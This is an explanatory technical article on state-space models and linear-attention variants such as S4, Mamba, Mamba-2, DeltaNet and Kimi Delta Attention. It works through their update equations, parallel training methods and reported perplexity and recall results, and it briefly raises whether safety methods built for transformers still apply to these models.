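# State-space models as alternatives to transformers: how they work, what they save and whether they change safety

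## What is a state-space model, and which part of a transformer does it replace?

A state-space model (SSM) is a neural network that processes a sequence by updating a fixed-size memory, its state, at every step. In language modelling, SSMs and their close relatives are the main alternative to attention, the transformer's core operation. Attention keeps a record of every earlier piece of text and looks back at all of it. The term "state-space model" is older than its use for text. Gu and Dao (2023) point out in *Mamba* that engineers and statisticians apply it to any recurrent process with a hidden state, including Kalman filters and hidden Markov models. Most large language models that use SSMs or their relatives also keep some attention layers.

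### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text, often words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary. Kimi K3, a model from July 2026, has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, according to its model card. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* estimates that splitting text into tokens makes the sequence roughly five times shorter than the raw characters.

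Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary being next. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. To write text, a program picks one token from the output, appends it and runs the model again. Next-token prediction is usually measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always spread its probability evenly over ten candidates, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10. Because perplexity averages over all tokens, two models can have the same perplexity and still differ considerably on one skill, such as finding a phone number that appeared much earlier.

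Inside the model, each token position has a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the vector at any depth is the token's original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

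Each block of layers has two parts. The first, which *Priming* (Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) calls the sequence-mixing sublayer, moves information between token positions. The second, a feed-forward network, transforms each position separately. Without sequence mixing, a model could only guess the next token from the current one, such as "Obama" from "Barack". In a transformer, attention does all of the mixing, and an SSM replaces attention.

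### What attention computes, and what it costs

For each token an attention layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To produce the output at position t, the layer takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every token up to and including t, which gives one score per token. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the sum of the values under those weights:

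outputₜ = Σᵢ≤ₜ softmax(qₜ·kᵢ / √d) vᵢ

Here d is the length of a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used eight heads with vectors of 64 numbers each. The operation itself makes a distant token no harder to reach than the previous one.

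Attention's compute and memory demands differ between the two phases of running a model. In prefill, the model reads the whole input in parallel, and each head scores every token against all the tokens before it. That takes about half a million scores for 1,000 tokens and about 50 million for 10,000, so ten times the text requires about a hundred times as many scores. In decoding, the model generates tokens one at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of everything before it. Recomputing them would be wasteful, so the model stores them in the KV cache, which grows by the same amount with every token. At the head sizes that Vaswani and colleagues chose, the cache holds 1,024 numbers per token in each attention layer, or about a billion per layer for a million-token input. Each layer has to read all its stored numbers again for every token the model generates.

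### Why the older recurrent networks lost

A recurrent network avoids the growing store. It carries a hidden state h from token to token and computes each new state from the previous one and the current input x:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The most successful version was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, of 1997. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (Feng, Tung and colleagues, 2024) gives its equations. An LSTM has a cell state that it partly erases and partly refills at each step. A forget gate sets how much of the old content stays, an input gate sets how much new content enters, and an output gate sets how much is passed to the rest of the network. Each gate is a nonlinear function of the current input and the previous hidden state, so the gates at token 500 can't be computed until token 499 has been processed, which in turn requires the result from token 498. During training the entire text is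 available, and a graphics processor could work on thousands of positions at once, but an LSTM has to process them in order.

Vaswani and colleagues compared attention with recurrence when they dropped recurrent layers. For n tokens, a recurrent layer needs a number of sequential operations proportional to n, while attention needs a constant number. Attention also needed fewer operations in total at the lengths people cared about then. With vectors of width d, attention takes on the order of n²d operations and a recurrent layer nd², so for a 50-token sentence and a width of 512, attention needs about a tenth as many. Their large translation model trained in three and a half days on eight processors. The n² term seemed fairly harmless in 2017 but became a problem once inputs ran to tens of thousands of tokens.

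### Making the update linear

In the same year Martin and Cundy (2017), in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length*, described the way out that SSMs now use. Keep the recurrence, but make it linear in the state:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ

The multiplier Aₜ and the addition bₜ may depend on the current token in as complicated a way as a designer likes. They may not depend on hₜ₋₁. Two consecutive updates then collapse into a single update of the same form:

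h₂ = A₂(A₁h₀ + b₁) + b₂ = (A₂A₁)h₀ + (A₂b₁ + b₂)

Neither bracket on the right contains a state, so a processor can compute the brackets for tokens 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and so on all at once, merge the pairs into fours and the fours into eights, and recover every state at the end. This procedure is called a parallel scan. *Advancing Regular Language Reasoning in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) gives the number of rounds for L tokens as log₂ L, rounded up, which is 17 for a text of 100,000 tokens. The older networks applied a tanh at each update, which prevents the updates from being merged in this way.

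Merging two steps means multiplying two matrices, which takes a lot of computation when the state is large, so Martin and Cundy allowed only diagonal matrices, in which each number in the state gets its own multiplier and doesn't mix with the others during the update. Many later SSMs, including Mamba, kept that restriction. The scan also has overhead. In Martin and Cundy's measurements, it ran at about a twentieth of the serial speed on sequences of 16 steps, but up to 40 times faster than serial on sequences of 65,536 steps. For complete networks, the speedup was at most about ninefold.

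Linear updates also limit what the layer can compute. However long the text is, it passes through only as many nonlinear steps as the network has layers, whereas an LSTM adds one with each token. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) regard linearity as a constraint that designers accepted out of necessity, and they present a way to use nonlinear updates instead. Their method treats all the states of a nonlinear network as unknowns in one large system of equations. It starts with a guessed solution, replaces the system with a linear approximation around that guess, solves the approximation with a parallel scan, and repeats. Three rounds were enough in every case they tried. They trained adapted LSTMs with 7 billion parameters to a perplexity comparable to that of transformers and Mamba-2 models of similar size, though this took extra computation. The result weakens the old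 objection to nonlinear recurrence, but the large models in current use still have linear updates.

After training, the same layer can run one step at a time and needs to keep only the latest state. For example, a head with vectors of 64 numbers and a 64 × 64 state stores 4,096 numbers. An attention head of the same width caches 128 numbers per token, so its cache is larger than the state from the 33rd token on. With wider heads, the cache overtakes the state slightly later, but the state still doesn't grow as tokens are added.

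### What stays the same

The rest of the block need not change. Experiments by Chattopadhyay and colleagues at Amazon Web Services provide good evidence for this. They replaced half of the attention layers in trained Qwen3 transformers with recurrent layers and carried over the embeddings, feed-forward networks and remaining attention layers. Each new layer started from the weights of the attention layer it replaced. The converted 8-billion-parameter models worked after further training on fewer than 150 billion tokens, compared with the 36 trillion originally used to train Qwen3-8B. At 32 billion parameters, a converted reasoning model came within about 1% of the original transformer after the same additional training. These results show that a transformer's feed-forward networks remain usable when many of the attention layers between them are replaced with recurrent ones. They do not show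 that attention is dispensable, because half of the attention layers remained.

Mamba is an exception to the two-sublayer design, because Gu and Dao merged the feed-forward part into the recurrent block and stacked copies of the combined block. Later hybrids have mostly returned to separate sublayers.

### The family

| Group | What happens at each token | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| State-space models | The layer multiplies the state by a factor or matrix that comes from a linear dynamical system, then adds the new input | S4, Mamba, Mamba-2 |
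| Linear attention | The layer lets the state decay, then adds the product of the token's value and key | RetNet, RWKV |
| Delta-rule layers | The layer subtracts what the state already returns for the key, then writes the new value | DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention |
| Hybrids | Some layers update a fixed-size state, others attend to a KV cache | Qwen3.5, Nemotron 3, Kimi K3 |

The first three groups have separate histories, and their authors use different vocabularies, but the computations are close. The link to attention is the softmax. Without it, the output at position t is the sum of (qₜ·kᵢ)vᵢ over the earlier tokens, and that sum can be regrouped:

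outputₜ = (Σᵢ≤ₜ vᵢkᵢᵀ) qₜ

The bracket is a matrix of fixed size, and each new token adds one term to it. Attention without the softmax is therefore already a recurrent layer. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) credits this observation to Katharopoulos and colleagues (2020) and extends it to a whole class of SSMs. With the softmax, the terms can't be regrouped this way, because every weight depends on the new query and all the keys together, so the layer has to keep the keys.

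Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, write the members of the family in one notation, and there the border between the first two groups nearly disappears. RetNet and Mamba-2 both compute

Sₜ = γₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

where S is the state and γ a decay factor. In RetNet γ is the same for every token, while in Mamba-2 it depends on the token. One of these counts as linear attention and the other as a state-space model. Delta-rule layers use a more elaborate multiplier, but their update is still linear in the state.

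Researchers don't yet agree on what to call these models. Gu and Dao reserved "SSM" for S4 and its descendants. Goomba Lab, Gu's research group, has since used it for the whole family, arguing that these models resemble one another far more than any of them resembles attention. Others prefer "linear attention" for mostly the same models. *Recurrent layer* is the more neutral term for a layer of any of the first three kinds in the table, and using it keeps "state-space model" for the first kind alone.

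A hybrid language model contains both recurrent and attention layers, while a pure recurrent model has no attention layers. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on the architecture of open-weight models, counts three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer in Qwen3.5, and 23 Mamba-2 layers to 6 attention layers in Nemotron 3 Nano. Kimi K3 has 69 recurrent layers and 24 attention layers. In November 2026, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reported the same three-to-one ratio as Qwen3.5. Some designs combine both operations in a single layer, and others, according to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), use sliding-window attention, which reaches back only over a fixed number of recent tokens (2,048 in the paper's tests).

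Many of the controlled experiments use small, pure recurrent models because they take little compute to train and are easy to analyze, but the large models people use are hybrids. A weakness caused by the fixed-size state in the small models may or may not remain in a hybrid where every fourth layer can look up earlier tokens directly.

This replacement raises two questions. The first is what abilities a language model gains and loses when most of its layers keep a compressed summary of the text instead of a full record. The second is whether existing safety methods still work. Researchers used transformers to develop many of their methods for inspecting language models, disrupting them and monitoring their reasoning, and some of these methods may depend on attention in ways that nobody had reason to check.

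## How does a Mamba layer turn a sequence into a fixed-size state?

A Mamba layer reads each token once and updates its state by the rule

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ

At each token, a Mamba layer keeps a fraction aₜ of the old state hₜ₋₁ and adds the input xₜ, scaled by bₜ. Earlier SSMs used the same a and b for every token. Mamba computes them from the current token, and most of its advantage over earlier SSMs on text comes from that change.

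### From continuous time to separate tokens

The rule comes from control theory, where engineers describe a system that changes smoothly over time with two equations:

h′(t) = A h(t) + B x(t)

y(t) = C h(t)

Here x(t) is the input at time t and y(t) is the output, each a single number. The state h(t) is a list of N numbers, and h′(t) is its rate of change. The N × N matrix A determines how the state changes without input. B is a list of N numbers that set how strongly the input affects each number in the state, and C is a list of N weights used to sum the state into the output. In a neural network, training sets A, B and C.

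The layer runs a separate copy of this system, called a channel, for each number in a token's vector. Gu and Dao mostly used N = 16, so a Mamba layer with 2,048 channels has a state of 32,768 numbers, whether it has processed ten tokens or a million.

Text arrives in separate tokens, so the equations have to become a rule for one token at a time. This conversion is called discretisation. Suppose the input stays at the value xₜ for a stretch of time Δ, the step size. Solving the first equation over that stretch gives the update rule above, with

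a = exp(ΔA)

b = A⁻¹(exp(ΔA) − I)B

where I is the identity matrix. If A is diagonal, as in Mamba, exp(ΔA) just means taking the exponential of each diagonal entry multiplied by Δ. The entries of A are negative, so every factor in a lies between 0 and 1 and old content fades. A longer step makes it fade more and gives the new input more weight.

The Mamba paper gives this formula, but the released code for Mamba and Mamba-2 uses the simpler b = ΔB. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later design from the same research line, points out this difference and gives the first derivation of the simpler version. The two versions nearly agree for small steps but differ considerably for large ones.

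For audio, the step size Δ is the time between two samples. Text has no equivalent interval, and Gu and Dao note that some SSMs skip the continuous equations and set a and b directly. In a language model, Δ is better understood as a single setting that controls both forgetting and writing.

### What HiPPO and S4 contributed

With an arbitrary matrix A, these systems retain past input poorly. *HiPPO* (Gu, Dao and colleagues, 2020) derives matrices that retain it well. It treats the input so far as a curve. A state of N numbers can't store an arbitrary curve exactly, but it can store the N coefficients of the polynomial that fits the curve best. The paper shows that as new input arrives, these coefficients follow a linear differential equation of the kind above. The designer chooses how much weight to give each moment of the past, and that choice determines A and B. The weight can decrease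 exponentially with age or be equal across the entire history.

The matrix from the equal-weight version became standard. For N = 3, its rows are (−1, 0, 0), (−1.73, −2, 0) and (−2.24, −3.87, −3). On a test in which a network reads images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time, replacing a random A with this matrix raised accuracy from 60% to 98%. This result is from *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021), which introduced S4.

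S4 made such a system cheap enough to train. As long as a, b and C are the same for every token, unrolling the update from an empty state gives, for the third token,

y₃ = Cb x₃ + Cab x₂ + Ca²b x₁

The weight on an earlier input depends only on how far back it is. The list of weights (Cb, Cab, Ca²b, …) is called a kernel, and sliding it along the input to compute every output is a convolution. The fast Fourier transform computes a convolution over L tokens in roughly L log L operations and processes all positions in parallel. An S4 model can therefore use the convolution for training and the recurrence for generation.

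The kernel was hard to compute because it requires the powers of A up to the sequence length L. S4's predecessor took on the order of N²L operations. Powers of a diagonal matrix are easy to compute, but changing coordinates to make the HiPPO matrix diagonal involves numbers as large as 2^(4N/3), which is more than 10²⁵ for N = 64, and rounding errors ruin the result. Gu and colleagues split the matrix into a part that can be diagonalised safely and a simple correction, which they handled separately. This reduced the number of operations to roughly N + L, apart from logarithmic factors. S4 then reached 88% accuracy on Path-X, a yes-or-no task with sequences of 16,384 steps, on which every earlier model had scored no better than guessing.

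Several groups later found that a purely diagonal A, initialised from part of the HiPPO matrix, performs about as well as the full one. In Gu and Dao's language tests, a Mamba model whose diagonal entries started at random values reached the same perplexity, 8.71, as one with the standard starting values. HiPPO was essential to getting S4 to work, but layers with selection seem to depend little on it for language modelling.

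### Why fixed parameters do badly on text

S4 came within 0.8 perplexity of a transformer on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The gap was larger when Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, trained models of about 125 million parameters on web text. S4D, the diagonal version of S4, reached a perplexity of 24.9 against the transformer's 20.6. They also tested two-layer models on repeating whatever followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. The transformer got every case right, while S4D got 35.6% right. Their own layer, H3, multiplied the outputs of two SSMs with other projections of the input, which allowed comparisons between tokens and brought the perplexity down to 21.0.

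A fixed kernel gives the token five places back the same weight whether it's a name or a comma. This is often reasonable for a sound wave, but it is a weakness in text, where the distance to the relevant word varies from sentence to sentence.

Gu and Dao isolated the problem with a task called Selective Copying. The model reads 4,096 tokens, most of them filler, and has to reproduce the 16 that carry data. If the data tokens are always the same distance from their place in the output, a fixed kernel of the right length can copy them without regard to their content. Selective Copying places them at random, so a fixed kernel fails. A plain two-layer S4 model scored 18.3%. When Gu and Dao let the parameters depend on the token and changed nothing else in the architecture, the score rose to 97.0%.

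### Selection

In Mamba, the step size Δₜ, the input map Bₜ and the output map Cₜ depend on the current token. A short convolution first mixes the last few tokens into the token's vector, and the layer then computes each of the three from the result with a learned linear function. The step size must be positive, so the layer passes its linear result z through the softplus function, ln(1 + eᶻ). A doesn't depend on the token, and doesn't need to, because it acts only through exp(ΔₜA), which already changes with Δₜ.

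The simplest case has one number in the state, with A = −1 and B = C = 1. The update becomes

hₜ = e^(−Δₜ) hₜ₋₁ + (1 − e^(−Δₜ)) xₜ

With a step size of 0.01, the layer keeps 99% of the old state and gives the new input a weight of 1%. With a step size of 2.3, it keeps about 10% and gives the input a weight of about 90%. Suppose the state starts at 0.5, left over from earlier text, and the layer reads one important token with an input value of 1, then four fillers with a value of −1 each. The fillers move the state in the opposite direction from the important token.

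| Token | Input | Selected step size | State with selection | State if every step is 0.01 | State if every step is 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important | 1 | 2.3 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Filler | −1 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.49 | −0.80 |
| Filler | −1 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.48 | −0.98 |
| Filler | −1 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.46 | −1.00 |
| Filler | −1 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.45 | −1.00 |

If every step is small, the important token barely enters the state, and if every step is large, the first filler overwrites it. Even the best intermediate step size does little better. When every step keeps the same fraction k of the state, the important token's final weight is (1 − k)k⁴, which is at most about 8%, and at that maximum each of the four fillers weighs more. With selection, the important token's final weight is 86%.

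In this special case, with z as above, e^(−Δ) equals 1/(1 + eᶻ), so the weight on the new input is the same S-shaped function of z that LSTMs use for their gates. Gu and colleagues had noticed in the HiPPO paper that a state of one number leads to a gated update. Mamba's gate doesn't depend on the previous state, unlike an LSTM's gates.

In practice, each channel's state has 16 numbers. By default, the diagonal of A starts at −1, −2 and so on down to −16, so the entries decay at different rates for the same step size. At Δ = 0.01, the slowest entry keeps 99% of its content for each token and the fastest keeps 85%. Bₜ controls how strongly the token is added to each entry, and Cₜ controls how much each entry contributes to the output. A very large step clears the state almost completely, which is useful when training data contains unrelated documents joined end to end.

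Gu and Dao measured the effect of making B, C and the step size depend on the token, using models of about 350 million parameters. With all three fixed, perplexity was 10.93. Making only B depend on the token lowered it to 10.15, only C to 9.98, and only the step size to 9.81. Making all three depend on the token lowered it to 8.71. Gu and Dao call the step size the most important of the three, though its lead over C is small.

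A second experiment varied the size of the state. With B and C fixed, enlarging the state from 1 to 16 numbers per channel lowered perplexity only from 9.88 to 9.81. When B and C depended on the token, so that each token affected where the layer wrote in the state and what it read from it, the same enlargement lowered perplexity from 9.73 to 8.71.

The layer has to set the step size when it reads a token, before any later question shows whether that token mattered. The worked example doesn't show this limit on selection, because the important tokens in the table were known in advance. In a real text, the layer can only rely on what it learned in training about which kinds of token tend to matter later.

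### Computing the states in parallel

Selection rules out the convolution. The weight that y₃ puts on x₁ is now C₃a₃a₂b₁, which depends on the actual tokens in between, so no single kernel fits every position. Mamba uses Martin and Cundy's parallel scan instead.

Let the pair (a, u) stand for the update "multiply the state by a, then add u", where u = bₜxₜ. The rule for merging two neighbouring updates is then:

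(a₁, u₁) then (a₂, u₂) = (a₂a₁, a₂u₁ + u₂)

This rule is associative, meaning the grouping doesn't matter. For three updates, combining the first two and then the third gives (a₃a₂a₁, a₃a₂u₁ + a₃u₂ + u₃), and so does combining the last two first. The order of the tokens still matters. *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026) explains that a scan can use any associative operation, including running sums and products.

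Take four tokens with the updates (0.5, 4), (1, 2), (0.5, 6) and (0.5, 8), and an initial state of 0. One at a time, the states are 4, then 6, then 0.5 × 6 + 6 = 9, then 0.5 × 9 + 8 = 12.5. The scan needs two rounds:

1. One processor combines the first two updates into (0.5, 6). At the same time another combines the last two into (0.25, 11).
2. One processor applies (0.25, 11) to the state after token 2, which is 6, and gets 0.25 × 6 + 11 = 12.5. At the same time another applies the third token's own update to that state and gets 9.

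All four states are now available.

Smith, Warrington and Linderman (2022), in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling*, had already used the scan in an S4-like layer called S5. They pointed out that the scan works even when *a* differs from step to step, which a convolution can't handle, and used this for measurements taken at irregular intervals. To keep the scan's computation manageable, however, they gave S5 a much smaller state than S4's.

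Mamba kept the large state and dealt with the memory problem by reducing how much data is moved. A scan produces a state after every token. For 2,048 tokens and a layer with 2,048 channels of 16 numbers each, those states contain 67 million numbers, while the output has only 4 million. A graphics processor has a large, relatively slow memory and a small, fast one, and moving numbers between them often takes longer than the arithmetic. Gu and Dao's program loads the parameters into the fast memory, discretises them, runs the scan and multiplies by C there, and writes back only the outputs. The intermediate states are needed again in training to work out how to adjust the parameters. The program recomputes them then, which turned out to be faster than storing and reloading them.

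### The layer as a matrix

Mamba gives every entry of the state its own decay factor. Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu published in 2024, simplifies this by using a single factor aₜ per token for all the state entries in a head, which typically has 64 or 128 channels. With that restriction, the layer can be written in a form that looks very much like attention.

Unrolling the update from an empty state shows that every output is a weighted sum of the inputs so far. Collecting the weights in a table gives a lower-triangular matrix M, with a row for each output and a column for each input. For four tokens it is:

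| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | C₁·B₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ | a₂ (C₂·B₁) | C₂·B₂ | 0 | 0 |
| y₃ | a₃a₂ (C₃·B₁) | a₃ (C₃·B₂) | C₃·B₃ | 0 |
| y₄ | a₄a₃a₂ (C₄·B₁) | a₄a₃ (C₄·B₂) | a₄ (C₄·B₃) | C₄·B₄ |

In general, the entry in row t and column s is Cₜ times the product of the decays from s + 1 to t, times Bₛ. (Dao and Gu fold the step size into B here.) An attention layer has a matrix of the same shape, in which the entry comes from the query at position t and the key at position s. C therefore corresponds to the query, B to the key and x to the value. Interpretability researchers can also read the Mamba layer's matrix the way they read attention patterns.

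A Mamba layer lacks two features of attention. The first is the softmax, which makes a high score for one token reduce the weight on all the others. Suppose the relevant token has a score of 10 and a thousand irrelevant ones have a score of 1 each. Softmax gives the relevant token 89% of the weight. If the layer uses the scores directly, as Mamba-2 does, and nothing has decayed, the relevant token's share is about 1%. Training can reduce this interference by making the B vectors of unrelated tokens nearly perpendicular to C, but vectors of N numbers can point in at most N mutually perpendicular directions.

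Mamba-2 also lacks attention's ability to look up an earlier token without any decay from the tokens in between. Each of those tokens multiplies the earlier token's weight by its own decay factor. If every factor is 0.99, the weight falls to 37% of its original value after 100 tokens and to about 0.004% after 1,000. A single token with a factor of 0.1 cuts the weight of everything before it in that head to a tenth, for every later output. A head can preserve old content by keeping its decay factors close to 1, but this also preserves content it doesn't need.

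In standard attention every head has its own queries and keys, but Dao and Gu had all heads in a layer share one B and one C, so the heads differ only in their inputs and their decay. In models of about 125 million parameters, sharing gave a perplexity of 11.66, compared with 12.06 when each head had its own B and C.

The title of their paper, *Transformers are SSMs*, is therefore broader than the result. Dao and Gu acknowledge that the equivalence holds only for certain kinds of attention and that their layer does not generalise softmax attention. This is because of the size of the state. Any rectangular block of M on or below the diagonal has rank at most N, so everything later tokens receive from earlier ones in a given channel has passed through N numbers. Reproducing the softmax exponential exactly would require infinitely many features for each token.

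### Working in chunks

A program can also compute the same outputs by filling in the matrix M and multiplying it by the inputs, as attention does, but that takes a number of operations proportional to the square of the sequence's length. The recurrence takes far fewer, but they are mostly small multiplications and additions, which suit graphics processors less well. Mamba's scan can't use these processors' fastest circuits, which multiply whole matrices. According to Fu and colleagues, an A100 processor can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second in those circuits and only 40 trillion outside them.

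Dao and Gu combined the two methods. They illustrate the idea with nine tokens in three chunks of three:

1. Within each chunk, the program computes the small triangular piece of M and multiplies it by the chunk's inputs. This gives each output's share from its own chunk.
2. For each chunk, it computes the state that the chunk would leave behind if it had started from an empty state.
3. It passes these states along from chunk to chunk with the usual decay, which gives the true state at every boundary.
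4. It multiplies the state entering each chunk by the decays and the C vectors inside it, and adds the result to the outputs.

For example, the first step computes what tokens 7 and 8 contribute to the output for token 8, and the state after token 6 carries the contributions of tokens 1 to 6. The result matches that of the plain recurrence, apart from rounding.

Only the third step is sequential. With 4,096 tokens and chunks of 64, the default in the published code, it goes through 64 chunks instead of 4,096 tokens. The other three steps are matrix multiplications that can run on all chunks at once. The within-chunk matrices have about 260,000 entries in total, while the full M would have almost 17 million. The total work still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

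Dao and Gu used the extra speed mainly to enlarge the state. Mamba's scan slows in proportion to N, while the chunked method handled states at least eight times as large with little slowdown. Raising N from 16 to 64 and then to 256 improved results each time on a synthetic test in which the model stores many key-value pairs and looks them up later. Mamba-2 also beat Mamba on this test when both had N = 16, and Dao and Gu say they aren't sure why.

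It is less clear whether the shared decay was worthwhile. With 2.7 billion parameters, Mamba-2 reached a perplexity of 6.09 on the Pile, a large text collection, compared with 6.22 for a Mamba model of about the same size. Lahoti and colleagues, who include Dao and Gu, later judged that Mamba-2 had given up some expressive power for faster training and that it performs worse than the original when both use the same resources to generate text.

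## How do later designs change what is written to the state and erased from it?

Linear attention only ever adds to its state:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

Suppose a key k has length 1, and a text gives it the value 5 and later changes that value to 7. The state then contains 5kᵀ + 7kᵀ, and a query equal to k returns 12 instead of 7.

Mamba-2's decay helps only a little. If the layer halves the state before the second write, the query returns 9.5. To get 7, the layer would have to multiply the old state by 0, which would also erase everything else stored in the head.

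### The delta rule

A delta-rule layer looks up what the state already returns for the new key and writes only the difference:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The write strength βₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token. In the example the state returns 5, so the difference is 2. At full strength (β = 1) the layer adds 2, and a later query returns 7. At β = 0.5 it returns 6. Most papers multiply out the brackets:

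Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

With β = 1 and a key of length 1, the bracket removes whatever the state holds in the direction of k and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. We can see this by adding a second item to the example, a value of 3 stored under a key perpendicular to the first.

| Rule for writing the 7 | First key returns | Second key returns |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 12 | 3 |
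| Halve the state, then add | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| Clear the state, then add | 7 | 0 |
| Delta rule at full strength | 7 | 3 |

The second item is unchanged only because its key is perpendicular. At full strength, the delta rule guarantees correct recall only for the newest association. Suppose the state holds just the 5, under the key (1, 0), and the layer writes 7 under the overlapping key (0.6, 0.8). Reading with the new key then returns 7, but reading with the old key returns 7.4 instead of 5. With plain addition, the new and old keys would return 10 and 9.2 respectively.

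The delta rule dates from 1960, when Widrow and Hoff used it to train simple adaptive circuits. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber applied it to linear attention in 2021 and called the result DeltaNet. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains the rule as learning that happens while the model reads. In this view, the state S holds the weights of a small linear model that should map each key k to its value v. The squared error on the current pair is ½‖Sk − v‖², and its gradient is (Sk − v)kᵀ. Subtracting β times the gradient from the state gives the delta rule, so the layer takes one step of gradient descent per token, with β as the learning rate. The state is reset for each text, while the trained parameters that produce the keys, values and write strengths stay fixed.

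Linear attention fits the same scheme with a different error, −(Sk)·v. Its gradient is −vkᵀ regardless of what the state returns, so the layer adds the same amount whether the stored value is already right or far off.

### How DeltaNet became trainable in parallel

Few people used DeltaNet at first because its 2021 implementation had to process tokens one at a time. Each correction depends on what the state currently returns, and so on all the earlier corrections. The update is linear in the state, so a parallel scan would work in principle, but it would have to store a full matrix for every token, and moving those matrices in and out of memory would take too long.

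Yang and colleagues found a way to compute the corrections without the intermediate states. Let uₜ = βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ) be what the layer actually writes at token t. Every state is then a plain sum of terms uᵢkᵢᵀ, as in linear attention with u in place of v. Putting that sum into the definition of u gives

uₜ = βₜ(vₜ − Σᵢ<ₜ uᵢ(kᵢ·kₜ))

This equation contains dot products between keys but no state. In the example, u₁ = 5 and u₂ = 7 − 5 × 1 = 2.

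The program splits the text into chunks, usually of 64 or 128 tokens. Within a chunk, the equations for u form a triangular system, in which each unknown depends only on the ones before it. The program computes all the dot products at once, inverts the small triangular matrix and obtains every u by matrix multiplication. This solution assumes that the state is empty at the start of the chunk. A second set of vectors, computed from the same inverse, accounts for what the real incoming state would have returned for each key. Only passing the state from one chunk to the next remains sequential, as in Mamba-2.

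This made it practical to train a 1.3-billion-parameter DeltaNet on 100 billion tokens, and training was considerably faster than Mamba's. DeltaNet's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 16.87, compared with 17.06 for Mamba. On a synthetic recall test it scored 100%, compared with Mamba's 90.4%. But the better rule didn't make up for a smaller state when the models had to extract facts from PDF documents. DeltaNet scored 17.2% on that task, while a linear-attention model with decay and a state twice as large scored 22.3%.

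Some of the gains came from a smaller change in how keys are scaled. The 2021 version scaled keys so that the absolute values of their entries summed to 1. Yang and colleagues scaled them to Euclidean length 1, which makes the clean erasure at β = 1 possible. In models of 340 million parameters, that change alone lowered perplexity from 31.1 to 28.0.

### Bringing decay back

DeltaNet can replace one item precisely, but it is slow to clear the whole state. Each token erases at most one direction, so emptying a full state with 128-number keys takes at least 128 tokens. Erasing everything at once would work better when a new document begins.

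Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, therefore combined the delta rule with Mamba-2's decay factor, here written α:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

This design, Gated DeltaNet, clears the head's state when α is near 0 and is the same as plain DeltaNet when α = 1. *SWGDN* (2026) splits the update into two steps, showing that the layer first decays the state and then computes the correction from what is left. If α is 0.9 in the two-item example, the 5 decays to 4.5 and the correction is 2.5, so the first key still returns 7. The second key returns 2.7.

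Yang and colleagues compared the three rules in models with 1.3 billion parameters that had to find an item hidden in a longer text. When the surrounding text was repetitive filler, which leaves little to store, DeltaNet found the item 98.8% of the time at about 8,000 tokens. Mamba-2 found it only 30.4% of the time, presumably because its decay had faded the item along with the filler. When the surrounding text was ordinary prose, DeltaNet fell to 18.6% at 4,000 tokens because it had no quick way to discard the prose, while Mamba-2 scored 56.2%. Gated DeltaNet scored 91.8% on the first test, slightly below DeltaNet, and 92.2% on the second, far above both other models. With 8,000 tokens of ordinary prose, however, it found the item only 29.6% of the time.

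The extra gate adds little computation. It is one number per head and token, and the chunked method needs only small changes because the decay between two tokens multiplies the dot product of their vectors.

### A decay rate for each part of the key

A single α still fades everything in a head at the same rate. Kimi Delta Attention, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, introduced at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses a separate decay factor for each coordinate of the key:

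Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Dₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

Here Dₜ is a diagonal matrix of the decay factors. In the two-item example, factors of 1 and 0.1 would keep the 5 intact and reduce the 3 to 0.3. One head can therefore keep a name in some coordinates for thousands of tokens while using others for the current sentence. Mamba also had separate decay rates for the entries of its state. Mamba-2 dropped them to make training faster, and Kimi Delta Attention partly restores them.

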